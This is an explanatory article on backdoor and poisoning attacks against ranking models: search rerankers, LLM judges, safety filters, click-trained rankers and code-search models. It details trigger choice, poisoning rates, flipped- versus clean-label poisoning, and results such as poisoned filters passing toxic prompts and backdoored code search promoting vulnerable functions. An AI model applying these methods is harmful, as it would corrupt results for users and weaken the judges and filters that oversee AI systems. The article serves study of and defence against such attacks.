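# Backdoors and click poisoning in the ranking stage of search and retrieval systems

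## How the ranking stage works and what it learns from

Large search systems rank documents for a query in two steps. A first-stage retriever quickly searches the whole collection and returns a candidate set, often 50 to 1,000 passages. A reranker then examines the candidates more slowly and selects the few that go on to the reader. The reader may be a person looking at a results page or a language model that composes an answer from the passages, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

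The reranker is a model that learns what counts as relevant from examples that people have labelled or from records of what earlier users clicked. Anyone who can tamper with this data may be able to change the order of the results. Researchers have studied two main ways of doing so. One is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen word or pattern appears in the input. The other is to fabricate clicks.

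### One query through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks a veterinary help service "is aspirin safe for cats". The service has cut its articles into chunks of at most a few hundred tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its retriever picks the 150 chunks that look closest to the question, the reranker scores each one for relevance, and the best 20 go into the language model's prompt. These numbers come from Anthropic's 2024 guide for developers, *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019), by contrast, describes a pipeline that retrieves about a thousand documents and passes on the top ten or fifty. Microsoft's commercial reranker grades at most 50 candidates, each on a scale from 0 to 4, according to its documentation, *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search*.

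Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, write the pipeline as one selection inside another. With s_r for the retriever's score and s_rr for the reranker's, the passages that reach the language model for a query q are

C*(q) = the top m by s_rr, out of the top k by s_r

and the model composes its answer from q and C*(q). In the veterinary example k is 150 and m is 20, so 130 chunks that the retriever thought promising drop out at the second step. Anthropic's measurements give some idea of what this step is worth. With plain embeddings, 5.7% of the relevant documents failed to make the top 20. Better-prepared chunks and an added word-matching search brought the figure down to 2.9%, and a reranker on top of that to 1.9%.

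The nesting also limits what a corrupted reranker can do. Microsoft explains in a technical post that a reranker "can only reorder what the L1 already found", where L1 is the retriever. *Learning-to-Rank with BERT in TF-Ranking* (2020) likewise treats the recall of the first 1,000 candidates as a ceiling on reranking quality for MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million passages on which many rerankers are trained. An attacker who wants to promote a passage through the reranker must therefore get it into the candidate set by some other means. Demotion doesn't require this step, because the victim's passage is already in the set. If that passage falls from fifth place to fortieth in a pipeline that keeps 20, it never reaches the language model.

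### Separate embeddings and joint reading

Retrievers of the older sort match words. The usual formula is BM25, which rewards a passage for containing the query's terms, the rarer ones especially. Many newer retrievers are bi-encoders, also called dual encoders. One encoder turns the query into a vector, another turns the passage into a vector, and the score is the dot product of the two:

s(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

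With vectors of only two numbers, a query at (0.6, 0.8) scores 1.02 against a passage at (0.5, 0.9) and 0.62 against one at (0.9, 0.1), so the first passage ranks higher. Since E_P doesn't need the query, the system can encode every passage beforehand. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes a well-known design of this kind. The system builds an index of passage vectors offline, then at query time encodes only the question and looks up its nearest neighbours.

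This speed requires giving each passage a single vector, fixed before any query arrives. Rozonoyer, You and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Ranking*, proved a limit on what such vectors can express. Ranking k points by their closeness to a query in n dimensions can produce at most k^(2n) orderings, whereas k documents have k! possible orderings. If n is smaller than ln(k!) / (2 ln k), no encoder can make every ordering possible. For 1,000 documents, n must be at least 428. This is a worst case, since no real service needs every possible ordering, but it helps explain why a second, more flexible model is useful.

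That second model is typically a cross-encoder, which processes the query and one passage together. Nogueira and Cho gave BERT, a pretrained language model, the query (cut to 64 tokens) followed by the passage, up to 512 tokens in total. A single-layer classifier turned BERT's summary vector for the pair into a probability that the passage was relevant. Every word of the query can affect how the model represents every word of the passage, so a passage that calls aspirin tolerable for dogs and toxic to cats can score differently for a query about dogs than for one about cats. Because the model processes both texts together, a backdoor trigger may sit in the query, in the passage, or in a combination of the two.

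Joint reading is too slow to apply to a whole collection. In a clustering example from *Sentence-BERT* (2019), BERT took about 65 hours to jointly read the roughly 50 million pairs that 10,000 sentences form, while comparing separate embeddings took about 5 seconds. At the same rate, jointly reading one query with each of the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages would take more than eleven hours, but doing so with 1,000 candidates would take about five seconds. Search systems therefore use separate embeddings to select candidates and joint reading to rank them. Rozonoyer and colleagues still call this standard practice, although they propose replacing both models with a language model that generates document identifiers directly.

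### Reranking with a language model

Large language models can also do the second step. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) compares the three common ways to prompt them to do this.

In pointwise reranking, the model scores each passage separately. Given a prompt about whether the passage is relevant, the model answers yes or no. The score is 1 + p(Yes) for a yes and 1 − p(No) for a no, so a yes with probability 0.7 scores 1.7 and a no with probability 0.8 scores 0.2. *ResRank* (2026) also classifies cross-encoders as pointwise, since they score one passage at a time. The weak point is calibration, because the scores must be comparable across passages that the model never compared.

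Pairwise reranking avoids this by showing the model two passages and asking which is better. A passage gets one point for each passage it beats and half a point for each tie. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 judgements, though sorting methods need far fewer.

In listwise reranking, the model receives many passages together and outputs an order, such as "2 > 3 > 1", without scores. Long candidate lists do not fit into the prompt, so *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced a sliding window that starts at the bottom of the list. With 100 candidates, a window of 20 and a step of 10, the model first orders passages 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and reaches the top after nine calls. A passage can move from the bottom of the list to the top only if it ranks in the upper half of each window along the way. Abdallah and colleagues rate sensitivity to input order as low for pointwise,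 medium for pairwise and high for listwise methods.

The terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise also describe how a ranker is trained, which can be confusing. A pairwise loss compares two passages during training, but the finished model may well score passages one at a time. Some language models need no ranking examples; the ranker in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* uses only a prompt. Others learn from a larger model's output. RankVicuna and RankZephyr, two open rerankers with 7 billion parameters, were trained on ranked lists of passages that OpenAI's GPT models had produced.

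### Learning from labelled pairs

The classic training signal is a query paired with a passage that a person has marked as relevant. MS MARCO supplies such labels for queries from real users. *Learning-to-Rank with BERT in TF-Ranking* describes the dataset's training file as a set of triples, each containing a query, a relevant passage and an irrelevant one. Each query has roughly 1,000 passages, and usually only one counts as relevant. Annotators looked at about ten passages per query, so "irrelevant" largely means that nobody marked the passage as relevant.

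From a triple (q, p⁺, p⁻) the model learns by a pairwise loss, of which the logistic form is

L(q, p⁺, p⁻) = log(1 + exp(s(q, p⁻) − s(q, p⁺)))

*GNN-encoder* (2022) uses a loss that compares one relevant passage with several irrelevant ones. With just one irrelevant passage, it reduces to a pairwise loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the relevant passage scores 2 and the irrelevant one 0, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts them until the relevant passage scores higher.

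Suppose someone swaps the labels in a triple that the model already ranks correctly by the same margin. The strength of the push on the score difference is 1 / (1 + exp(s(q, p⁺) − s(q, p⁻))), or 0.12 for the honest triple and 0.88 for the swapped one. The swapped triple pushes about seven times as hard because its labels contradict the model's current scores. This arithmetic covers only a single training step. Over a whole training run, thousands of honest triples push the other way, and whether a few false ones can outweigh them has to be tested by experiment.

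Nogueira and Cho trained with a pointwise loss instead, which treats each passage separately and penalises low probabilities for relevant passages and high ones for irrelevant passages. Their best model was trained on 12.8 million query-passage pairs, but 100,000 pairs, less than 0.3% of the available data, were enough to beat the previous best system on MS MARCO. A pretrained model needs few examples to learn to rank, which helps developers and may also help attackers.

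### Learning from clicks

Human relevance labels are expensive and go out of date. Clicks are abundant and follow users' changing preferences, according to *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019), and for private collections such as email they are the only labels available on a large scale. Commercial search engines use them. A system can log clicks and train on them later, or it can continually update its ordering from clicks on the lists it shows, which is called online learning to rank.

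A click is poor evidence of relevance because people click on what they see. Position bias means that a result gets more clicks simply because it is higher on the page. To learn relevance from clicks, the system needs a click model, which is a formal account of how users look through a list and decide what to click.

The position-based model assumes that a user clicks on a document after examining it and finding it attractive, and that the chance of examination depends on the position alone:

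P(click) = examination probability of the position × attractiveness of the document

Suppose users examine position 1 with probability 0.9 and position 5 with probability 0.3. Document A is in position 1 and has an attractiveness (the probability that a user who examines it clicks) of 0.2. Document B is in position 5 and has an attractiveness of 0.5. Over 1,000 showings, A collects about 180 clicks and B about 150, so a learner that ignores position would rank A higher. The usual correction, inverse propensity scoring, divides each document's clicks by the examination probability of its position. This gives A 180 / 0.9 = 200 and B 150 / 0.3 = 500, which correctly ranks B above A.

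The correction gives a click at position 5 a weight of 3.3 and a click at position 1 a weight of 1.1, so a fabricated click that the system cannot distinguish from a real one counts three times as much at position 5 as at position 1. Honest users also add noise. Agarwal and colleagues add trust bias to the model to account for people who click on an irrelevant document near the top because they trust the engine. If a quarter of the people who examine document A and would otherwise not click on it do so for this reason, its click probability at the top rises from 0.18 to 0.36. In three sets of click logs from personal search, including Gmail's and Google Drive's, most of the noise came from irrelevant documents near the top.

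In the cascade model, by contrast, the user considers each result in turn from the top and stops at the first click. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses both models. If three results have attractiveness 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the first gets the click with probability 0.5. The second gets it with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, because the user must first pass over the result above. For the third, the probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 21% of cases, the user clicks nothing.

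The same click record supports different conclusions under each model. Under the position-based model, an unclicked result may be unattractive, or the user may never have looked at it. Under the cascade model, a click on the third result means that the user saw the first two and rejected them, but it gives no information about the results below. A learner that assumes the cascade model therefore treats a single false click on the third result as evidence for that result and against both results above it.

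### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoored ranker scores ordinary inputs almost the same way a clean ranker would, so tests on clean queries will not reveal the backdoor. When an input contains the trigger (a word, a phrase or some other pattern), the ranker gives it the high or low score the attacker wants. Researchers have planted such backdoors in text rerankers.

The literature uses "trigger" in two senses. A backdoor's trigger works because somebody trained the model to respond to it. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, also use the word for a short string of text that raises a passage's score when added to the front. To find the string, they query a ranker that they cannot inspect, train a copy of it on the rankings it returns, and search using the copy. This attack doesn't alter the ranker. It exploits a weakness left by honest training, so cleaning up the training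 data would not defend against it. From here on, "trigger" means only the trigger of a backdoor.

Depending on the study, the poisoning rate is the share of training examples, clients (the users' devices, in systems that train on them) or documents that the attacker controls, and the choice makes a great difference. Five hundred false triples among 500,000 give a poisoning rate of 0.1% of training examples. Ten planted passages among the 8.8 million in MS MARCO are about 0.0001% of documents, but if all ten reach a candidate set of 150, they make up nearly 7% of the reranker's input for that query.

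### What an attacker might control

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker does | Effect on the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Adds query-passage pairs or changes their labels | Changes it at the next training run |
| Released weights | Publishes a reranker that already contains a backdoor | Changes it for whoever installs that copy |
| Real users' click records | Rewrites clicks before the ranker learns from them (click editing) | Changes it, if it learns from clicks |
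| Fake or hired users | Adds clicks and leaves real ones untouched (click injection) | Changes it, if it learns from clicks |
| Documents only | Adds or alters text in the collection (corpus poisoning) | Leaves it as it was |

An attacker who releases model weights has the most control, since he runs the training himself and the victim sees only the result. The backdoor may also reach the victim indirectly. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a backdoor in one model can persist in a second model trained to imitate it, so small rerankers that learn from large ones could inherit a backdoor.

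Click injection and click editing require very different access. A person with a thousand fake accounts can inject clicks but can't edit anyone else's. In the formal setting of Zuo and colleagues, the attacker sees the list that the system showed and the clicks that it received, then decides which clicks reach the learner. Zuo and colleagues mention malicious users in their introduction, but an ordinary user could not do this. The attacker would have to be inside the logging system, or between it and the ranker.

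Lowering a rival's click rate takes more actions by injecting fake visits than by editing recorded clicks. Suppose a result has 180 clicks in 1,000 showings, and an attacker wants to cut its click rate from 18% to 10%. With editing, he deletes 80 clicks. With injection, he must add 800 visits that see the result but don't click it, which is ten times as many actions, all visible to anyone monitoring the traffic. A proof or simulation that assumes editing therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to fake users.

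Nie and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert or modify a limited number of documents but cannot change the retriever, the reranker or the language model. This attacker changes only what the ranker reads, so the effect ends if the operator deletes the documents. If a ranker has learned from poisoned examples, however, the effect remains after the examples are gone, until someone retrains or replaces the ranker.

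In some datasets, however, the documents themselves supply the training labels. TREC-CAR, the other dataset that Nogueira and Cho used, has no human labels in its training set. Each query joins the title of a Wikipedia article to one of its section headings, and the paragraphs under that heading count as relevant. Anyone who writes a paragraph in such a collection before the dataset's makers copy it therefore also creates a training label.

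## Experiments that plant a trigger in a text reranker

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to rank MS MARCO passages after inserting the token "cf" into a tenth of the training passages. The trained model ranked a passage containing "cf" first for nearly every test query. This appears to be the only published experiment that plants a backdoor in a text reranker. The paper is mainly about language models that grade other models' answers, and it covers the reranker in one paragraph and a small table, as the last of three case studies. Tong and colleagues don't explain how the poisoned passages changed the ranker, so a worked example comes before the results.

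### How a trigger comes to count as relevance

Take the query "is aspirin safe for cats" again, with two passages. One explains that aspirin is toxic to cats, and the other is about grooming dogs. Suppose the ranker's score has only two weights:

s(q, p) = a · m + w · t

Here m is 1 if the passage answers the query and 0 otherwise, and t is 1 if the passage contains "cf" and 0 otherwise. BERT-base has about 110 million weights, but two, a and w, are enough to show why clean training data doesn't cancel the attack. At the start, a is 2 and w is 0, so the aspirin passage scores 2 and the grooming passage scores 0, with or without "cf".

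The attacker puts "cf" in front of the grooming passage and submits a triple that labels it relevant and the aspirin passage irrelevant. As with the swapped triple in the previous section, the pairwise loss is 2.13 and training pushes with a strength of 0.88 to reverse the order. Either lowering a or raising w would do this. If nine triples in ten are honest, they push a up with a combined strength of about 0.11 (0.9 × 0.12), while the poisoned tenth pushes it down with about 0.09 (0.1 × 0.88), so the two nearly cancel and a rises slightly. No honest triple contains "cf", so nothing offsets the upward push on w.

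If training follows these pushes in small steps, a is about 4 by the time w reaches 6.

| Passage | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin is toxic to cats | 2 | 4 |
| Dog grooming | 0 | 0 |
| Dog grooming, with "cf" in front | 0 | 6 |

The loss on the poisoned triple has fallen from 2.13 to 0.13, and the loss on an honest one from 0.13 to 0.02. When the ranker is tested without "cf", the score gap between the good and the bad passage grows from 2 to 4, so the poisoned model looks like an improvement. Because the weight w does not depend on the query, the token also raises a passage's score for queries that the attacker never included in the training data.

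*Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), a survey of backdoors in text models, describes the same outcome for classifiers. After training minimises the combined loss on original and poisoned examples, the trigger determines the label regardless of the rest of the text.

At first, the choice of loss makes little difference to how strongly training raises the score of the attacker's passage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), an overview of fast decision models, describes pointwise training of cross-encoders as binary cross-entropy on single passages, and listwise training as cross-entropy over the scores of a whole list. Suppose the attacker has labelled the grooming passage relevant. If a pointwise ranker gives it a 5% chance of being relevant, the gradient on its score has a magnitude of 0.95. With the listwise loss, if the aspirin passage scores 2 and three others, including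 the attacker's, score 0, the magnitude is 0.90.

Training also exposes the model to the trigger many times. *Learning-to-Rank with BERT in TF-Ranking* trained its models on 384 query-passage pairs per step for 50,000 steps. If an attacker controlled 10% of the training pairs, about 38 pairs in every step would contain the trigger. At 0.1%, one pair would contain it every two or three steps, or about 19,000 pairs over the whole run.

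### Trigger position and labels

An attacker who writes passages can add a trigger to any passage he wants to promote. When the trigger is in the query instead, searchers type it without knowing. All candidates for a query share the same query text, so a trigger that raised every score by the same amount would not change their order. The ranker must therefore learn a conditional rule, such as placing passages that name a certain brand first whenever the query contains the word "cheapest".

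The attacker can also split the trigger between the query and the passage, so that the backdoor activates only when both parts are present. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes a first-stage retriever whose backdoor responds to grammatical errors in both texts. The retriever behaves normally when the query has no errors, so a tester who tries suspicious passages with error-free queries would miss the backdoor.

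The attacker's control over labels matters at least as much as the position of the trigger. The grooming example uses flipped-label poisoning, where an irrelevant passage containing the trigger is labeled "relevant". An auditor who rereads the training pairs can spot the wrong label. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. The attacker writes good passages that contain the trigger and waits for honest annotators to mark them relevant, so the trigger appears only in relevant passages in the training data.

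In the two-weight ranker, clean-label poisoning is much weaker than flipping labels. Because "cf" sits in a passage that already scores 2, the push on w starts at 0.12, compared with 0.88 with a flipped label. If a stays at 2 while w rises to 2, the push drops to 0.02 with a clean label and 0.50 with a flipped one. The clean-label passage's content already accounts for most of its label, so training adds little weight to the token.

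### The BERT experiment

Tong and colleagues attacked a reranker built on BERT-base-uncased, the smaller of the two original BERT sizes. They trained it on 200,000 MS MARCO passages, of which 20,000 (10%) contained "cf". The test set had 6,980 queries, and an attack counted as a success if the poisoned document ranked first.

| Measure | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 96.9% | 0.687% |
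| In top 5 | 98.0% | 3.13% |
| In top 10 | 98.5% | 6.81% |
| MRR@10 | 0.205 | 0.226 |

The document came first for about 6,760 queries in the poisoned condition and about 48 in the clean condition. The clean percentages are close to what chance would give in a list of 150, where a randomly placed passage would come first 0.67% of the time and reach the top ten 6.7% of the time. Tong and colleagues don't give the length of their candidate lists, but these results suggest that the document had no particular merit and rose because of the backdoor.

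They don't define "clean" for this table either. In their experiments on judges, the figures before poisoning come from an unpoisoned judge given text that contains the trigger. If the same holds here, the control shows that "cf" doesn't promote passages in an unpoisoned BERT. That is worth checking because *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024), a survey of attacks on rankers, reports that adding words from a small recurring set can promote irrelevant documents. If "clean" instead means the poisoned model given passages without the token, the control shows only that the model doesn't promote those passages when the token is absent. Even then, a weakness that BERT had without poisoning would be unlikely to explain a 97% success rate.

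The last row is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't identify the target passage. MRR@10, or mean reciprocal rank, gives each query 1 point if the target passage is first, 1/2 if it is second and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, with nothing below that, and averages over the queries. The target is most likely a passage that annotators marked relevant, in which case poisoning reduced ordinary ranking quality by about 9%. It can't be the poisoned document, because first place in 96.9% of queries would give at least 0.969, not 0.205, and the clean column's percentages would allow at most about 0.025. The lists used to compute the 0.205 probably didn't contain the planted document, since it would have pushed nearly every relevant passage down a place and lowered the average further.

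On that reading the clean model was already a poor ranker. According to the project's code notes, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms, Nogueira and Cho's BERT reranker reached an MRR@10 of 0.365 on the MS MARCO development queries, and Conv-KNRM, an older neural ranker, reached 0.290. The clean model's 0.226 is below both, although differences in candidate lists may account for part of the gap. A weak ranker may also be easier to hijack, because if it scores good passages only slightly above bad ones, a trigger needs only a small weight to override the difference. It is therefore uncertain whether 20,000 poisoned passages would have the same effect on a strong reranker.

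Tong and colleagues also don't explain how they labelled the poisoned passages, so it is unclear whether the attack needed flipped labels. They call the model a retriever on their conference poster but describe a reranker in the paper. They report no tests of whether the planted document would get through a first-stage retriever or what a language model would answer after reading the reordered list.

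The trigger "cf" is an awkward choice for search because "CF" is a common abbreviation for cystic fibrosis, and an uncased model treats the two as the same token. A deployed ranker with this backdoor might place cystic fibrosis pages at the top for unrelated queries, which someone would probably notice.

### Lower poisoning rates and subtler triggers in judges

The nearest evidence on weaker attackers comes from the main experiments in *BadJudge*, which study language-model judges. A judge scores a response to an instruction much as a pointwise reranker scores a passage for a query. A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses, as a language model does with passages in pairwise reranking.

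Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, to act as a judge, using 100,000 responses graded from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of the training data. They tried three triggers: the token "cf", a Biblical style of writing, and an unusual sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause. They trained a second model to include the trigger in every response, and had the judge grade its responses to 80 prompts. The attack success rate is the share of these responses that received a 5.

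They also defined three levels of access. With minimal access, the attacker writes the inputs but controls neither the labels nor which examples enter the training set, as when someone plants text on websites that a developer later scrapes. Partial access adds control of the labels, which a malicious annotator has. With full access, the attacker also selects the examples to poison, as when he trains the model himself and publishes its weights.

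| Access | "cf" | Biblical style | Unusual syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0% → 1.25% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Partial | 0% → 25% | 13.8% → 85% | 0% → 10% |
| Full | 0% → 93.8% | 5% → 62.5% | 5% → 87.5% |

Minimal access amounts to clean-label poisoning, because Tong and colleagues added the trigger only to responses that already had the top score. This attack almost never produced a score of 5. The trigger "cf" raised the average score from 1.31 to 2.33, while the two subtler triggers lowered it slightly. These results agree with the two-weight example, but the comparison isn't quite fair because fewer examples may have been poisoned. The five scores are equally common in the training data, so if the random subset was 10% of the examples, only about 2% would have received the trigger.

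The results in the middle of the table are less reliable. At the partial level, about a fifth of the poisoned examples would have had the top score anyway, while at the full level none would have. Despite this modest difference in data, success with "cf" rises from 25% to 93.8%, and success with the Biblical style falls from 85% to 62.5%. Tong and colleagues report averaging their main results over three random seeds, but every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/80, as it would be for a single run on 80 prompts. The difference between 1.25% and 93.8% is too large to be noise, but smaller differences may be noise.

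Subtle triggers did worse on pairwise judges. With full access, "cf" raised the share of comparisons that the attacker's model won from 22.5% to 95%, but the Biblical style lowered it from 21.2% to 10% and the unusual syntax lowered it from 21.2% to 6.25%. The "cf" backdoor also reduced the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean responses from 78.75% to 53.8%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Tong and colleagues call this drop slight, but an operator who ran a routine quality check would very likely reject such a model.

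Lower poisoning rates still worked with "cf" and full access. The appendix gives these results for the pointwise judge:

| Poisoning rate (share of training examples) | Responses scored 5 | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.3% | 22.5% |
| 2% | 67.5% | 23.75% |
| 5% | 95% | 35% |
| 10% | 95% | 45% |
| 20% | 97.5% | 27.5% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, the backdoor worked but agreement fell to half of its original 45%, so the low rate did not make this attack hard to notice. The main text gives different figures for the same rate, 81.2% success and a loss of about five points in agreement. For the pairwise judge, it reports 98.8% success at 1%, higher than at 10%.

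A percentage may also be the wrong measure of how much poisoned data an attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor in a language model stays nearly the same as the training set grows. If rerankers behave likewise, the relevant figure in the BERT experiment is its 20,000 poisoned passages. A training set as large as Nogueira and Cho's 12.8 million pairs would then offer little protection, since 20,000 is only 0.16% of it. Nobody appears to have tested this on a reranker, and the BERT experiment used a single poisoning rate, so it is unclear whether 20,000 was far more than the attack needed.

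An attacker who publishes weights isn't limited in how much training data he can poison, because the data is his own. Developers often install rerankers that someone else has trained. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* loads a ready-made MS MARCO cross-encoder by name and uses it to cut 100 candidates to ten. *DisarmRAG* (2025), which concerns poisoned retrievers, points out that safe file formats for model weights block hidden executable code but not backdoors encoded in the weights themselves.

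Other scoring models can learn triggers too. In the same paper, Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of a small safety filter. The share of toxic prompts it classified as safe rose from 45% to 83% (the abstract gives 89%), while its accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 92.7%. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, describes a similar attack on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A few poisoned examples link a trigger phrase to the reward, and this link then influences the language model trained on those rewards.

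### Averaging weights as a repair

Tong and colleagues tried to detect triggers in the inputs with ONION, a filter that flags a word if the sentence becomes more natural without it. ONION caught 93.75% of the responses containing "cf" but also flagged 82.5% of the responses without any trigger, a rate at which a search service filtering its passages would lose most of its collection.

They recommend model merging instead. Two models that started from the same base are combined by averaging their weights:

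θ_merged = ½ θ_A + ½ θ_B

Tong and colleagues merged a poisoned pointwise judge with a poisoned pairwise judge. The merged model takes no more compute to run than either original. With full access and the "cf" trigger, merging cut the share of responses scored 5 from 93.8% to 0% and raised agreement with GPT-4o-mini from 45% to 53.8%. Further fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack's success rate to 6.25% but also lowered agreement to 35%. Adding worked examples to the judge's prompt cut the success rate only to 75%.

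Merging weakens the backdoor partly by diluting it. Suppose an operator averages the poisoned two-weight ranker (a = 4, w = 6) with a clean one (a = 4, w = 0). The result has a = 4 and w = 3, so the grooming passage with "cf" scores 3 and drops below the aspirin passage. If both rankers had learned the trigger equally well, their average would still have w = 6 and the attack would still work. Tong and colleagues merged two poisoned judges, so dilution with a clean model doesn't explain their result. They suggest on the poster that because training is partly random, each model stores the backdoor in different parameters, and averaging weakens both copies.

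That account fits the pointwise result better than the pairwise one. When Tong and colleagues gave the merged model pairwise comparisons, the attacker's success rate fell only from 95% to 58.8% with full access, and it rose from 31.2% to 46.2% with minimal access. If different storage locations fully explained the results, the backdoors in both skills should have weakened to a similar degree. One judge had also learned to respond to the trigger with a score of 5 and the other with a choice of letter, and this mismatch may have helped remove the pointwise backdoor.

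Tong and colleagues did not test merging on the BERT reranker. An operator could train two rerankers from the same base and average them, but if both were trained on the same poisoned passages, they would share the trigger and the response to it, and they would lack the mismatch between pointwise and pairwise training. Merging with a reranker trained on independent data looks more promising, though nobody appears to have tested that either.

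### Research since BadJudge

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on a current cross-encoder or language-model reranker. Researchers have planted backdoors in code-search models and dense retrievers, and recent research on RAG backdoors has focused on components other than the reranker. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes training-time backdoors in the retriever or in the language model that writes the answer. In *RAGLeak* (2026), fine-tuning teaches the answering model to output the retrieved passages in encoded form when the query contains a trigger. This leaks a private collection without any change to the retriever.

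Most recent attacks on rankers alter the documents and leave the model unchanged. *Led to Mislead* (2026) describes a method that adds text to a chosen document until it reaches the top k results, while keeping the document natural to read. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) describes an attack on language models that rank product lists. When Nie and colleagues had no access to the real reranker, they optimised passages against a substitute cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. They found that the passages transferred well to other rerankers of the same architecture class.

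An attacker who can write a persuasive passage may therefore see little reason to tamper with training, although a backdoor would provide a trigger that works for any query without optimising each new document. The resources required are unlikely to have prevented a replication, since Tong and colleagues released their code and training one of their 7-billion-parameter judges took about five hours on four graphics cards.

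## Experiments on code search and recommendation models

Code search engines and recommenders also use models trained to rank items. In code search, a developer types a description such as "remove a file", and the model ranks functions by how well they match it. A recommender ranks products or films using the person's history instead of a query. Researchers have planted triggers that raise a chosen item's rank in both kinds of model, and their experiments cover more models, triggers and defences than the one experiment on a BERT reranker.

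Many code search models encode the query and the code separately, like a first-stage retriever. Only those that process the two together resemble a cross-encoder, and it isn't always clear from the studies which kind was attacked.

### Logging code as a trigger

In *You See What I Want You to See*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe their attack as the first backdoor in neural code search. They used the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions from GitHub. Each of its 457,461 functions comes with an English description, which serves as the search query for that function. To poison the training data, they picked a common query word, "file", and added a few lines of logging code to functions whose descriptions contain it. The lines include a loop that runs zero times, so each function works as before.

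The trigger is harmless by itself. Once the model has learned it, the attacker adds the same lines to a function with a security flaw. In one example, a function that deletes files through an unsafe shell command rose from ninth place to first in the poisoned model's results for the query "Remove a file, and don't get annoyed if it doesn't exist".

To measure the effect, Wan and colleagues added the trigger to the function in the middle of each ranked list and recorded the function's new position as a percentage of the list's length. The results below come from poisoning every training function whose description contains "file", which make up 6.2% of all training examples.

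| Model | Encoding of query and code | Position, clean model | Position, poisoned model | Reached top 5 | MRR on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | Separate | 50.4% | 4.4% | 73.0% | 0.191 → 0.164 |
| Transformer | Separate | 48.9% | 7.9% | 5.2% | 0.578 → 0.577 |
| CodeBERT | Unclear | 43.8% | 29.1% | 0% | 0.929 → 0.918 |

The BiRNN is an older type of network that reads text in both directions, and CodeBERT is a version of BERT pretrained on code. The BiRNN was a poor search model to begin with. Its MRR fell by 14% in this test but did not fall when Wan and colleagues randomised the wording of the logging lines.

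For queries without "file", the trigger had the opposite effect. In the poisoned BiRNN, it pushed the function down to 82.7%, near the bottom of the list. A model can easily learn such a conditional rule even if it encodes the query and the function separately. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed vector t to a function's embedding. The score then changes by E_Q(q) · t, which depends only on the query. With t = (0, 0.5), a "file" query at (0.6, 0.8) adds 0.4 to the function's score, while a query at (0.6, −0.8) subtracts 0.4.

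Getting into the top five required poisoning nearly all the "file" functions. The BiRNN's top-five rate fell from 73% to 11.1% when Wan and colleagues poisoned three quarters of them, and to 0.3% when they poisoned one quarter. They imagine an attacker who uploads functions to GitHub and uses fake accounts to star and fork the repository until somebody includes it in a dataset. This attacker could add thousands of functions but couldn't edit other people's, so the lower figures seem closer to what the attacker could achieve.

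CodeBERT matters most here because it may read the query and the code together. Its pretraining joins the two into one sequence, but Wan and colleagues don't say whether their fine-tuned version does the same. They call CodeBERT relatively robust, but its resistance depended on the target word. When the word was "data", the same trigger moved functions to 13.8% in CodeBERT's ranking.

### A suffix in a function name

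Developers can easily spot triggers made of logging lines that do nothing. BADCODE, the attack in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023), instead adds its trigger as a short extension to the name of the function or its least frequent variable, much as a programmer might rename add() to add_num().

An example attack targets the query "return whether the given URI is valid", where a URI is an address such as a web link. For this query, a clean CodeBERT model ranks a flawed function 13th. The function comes from OAuthLib, a Python library for web authorisation. Its pattern for recognising one type of address is incomplete, which lets an outsider disable an application by sending it a malicious link. To promote this function, the attacker first adds "sh" to names in harmless training functions whose descriptions contain "URI". When the operator trains the model on these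 functions, the model learns to associate "URI" in a query with "sh" in the code. The attacker then adds "sh" to a name in the flawed function, which needs no description, and the poisoned model ranks it first for the same query.

The attack's success depends on which extension is used. Sun and colleagues chose tokens that are common in functions matching the target word and uncommon in functions matching other frequent query words. For "file", these include "wb", which Python programmers write when they open a file for writing. In a test on this word, four tokens chosen this way moved functions to an average rank of 21.3%, while four random tokens moved them only to 44.9%. A random token has no existing link with the target word, so the model has more to learn from the same number of examples.

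The main experiments used the same Python collection and started from the middle of the list again. The poisoning rate was 6.2% of training examples for "file", 5.1% for "data" and 11.9% for "return".

| Target word | Model | Clean | Logging trigger | Name suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| file | CodeBERT | 46.9% | 34.2% | 10.4% |
| file | CodeT5 | 45.3% | 23.5% | 10.2% |
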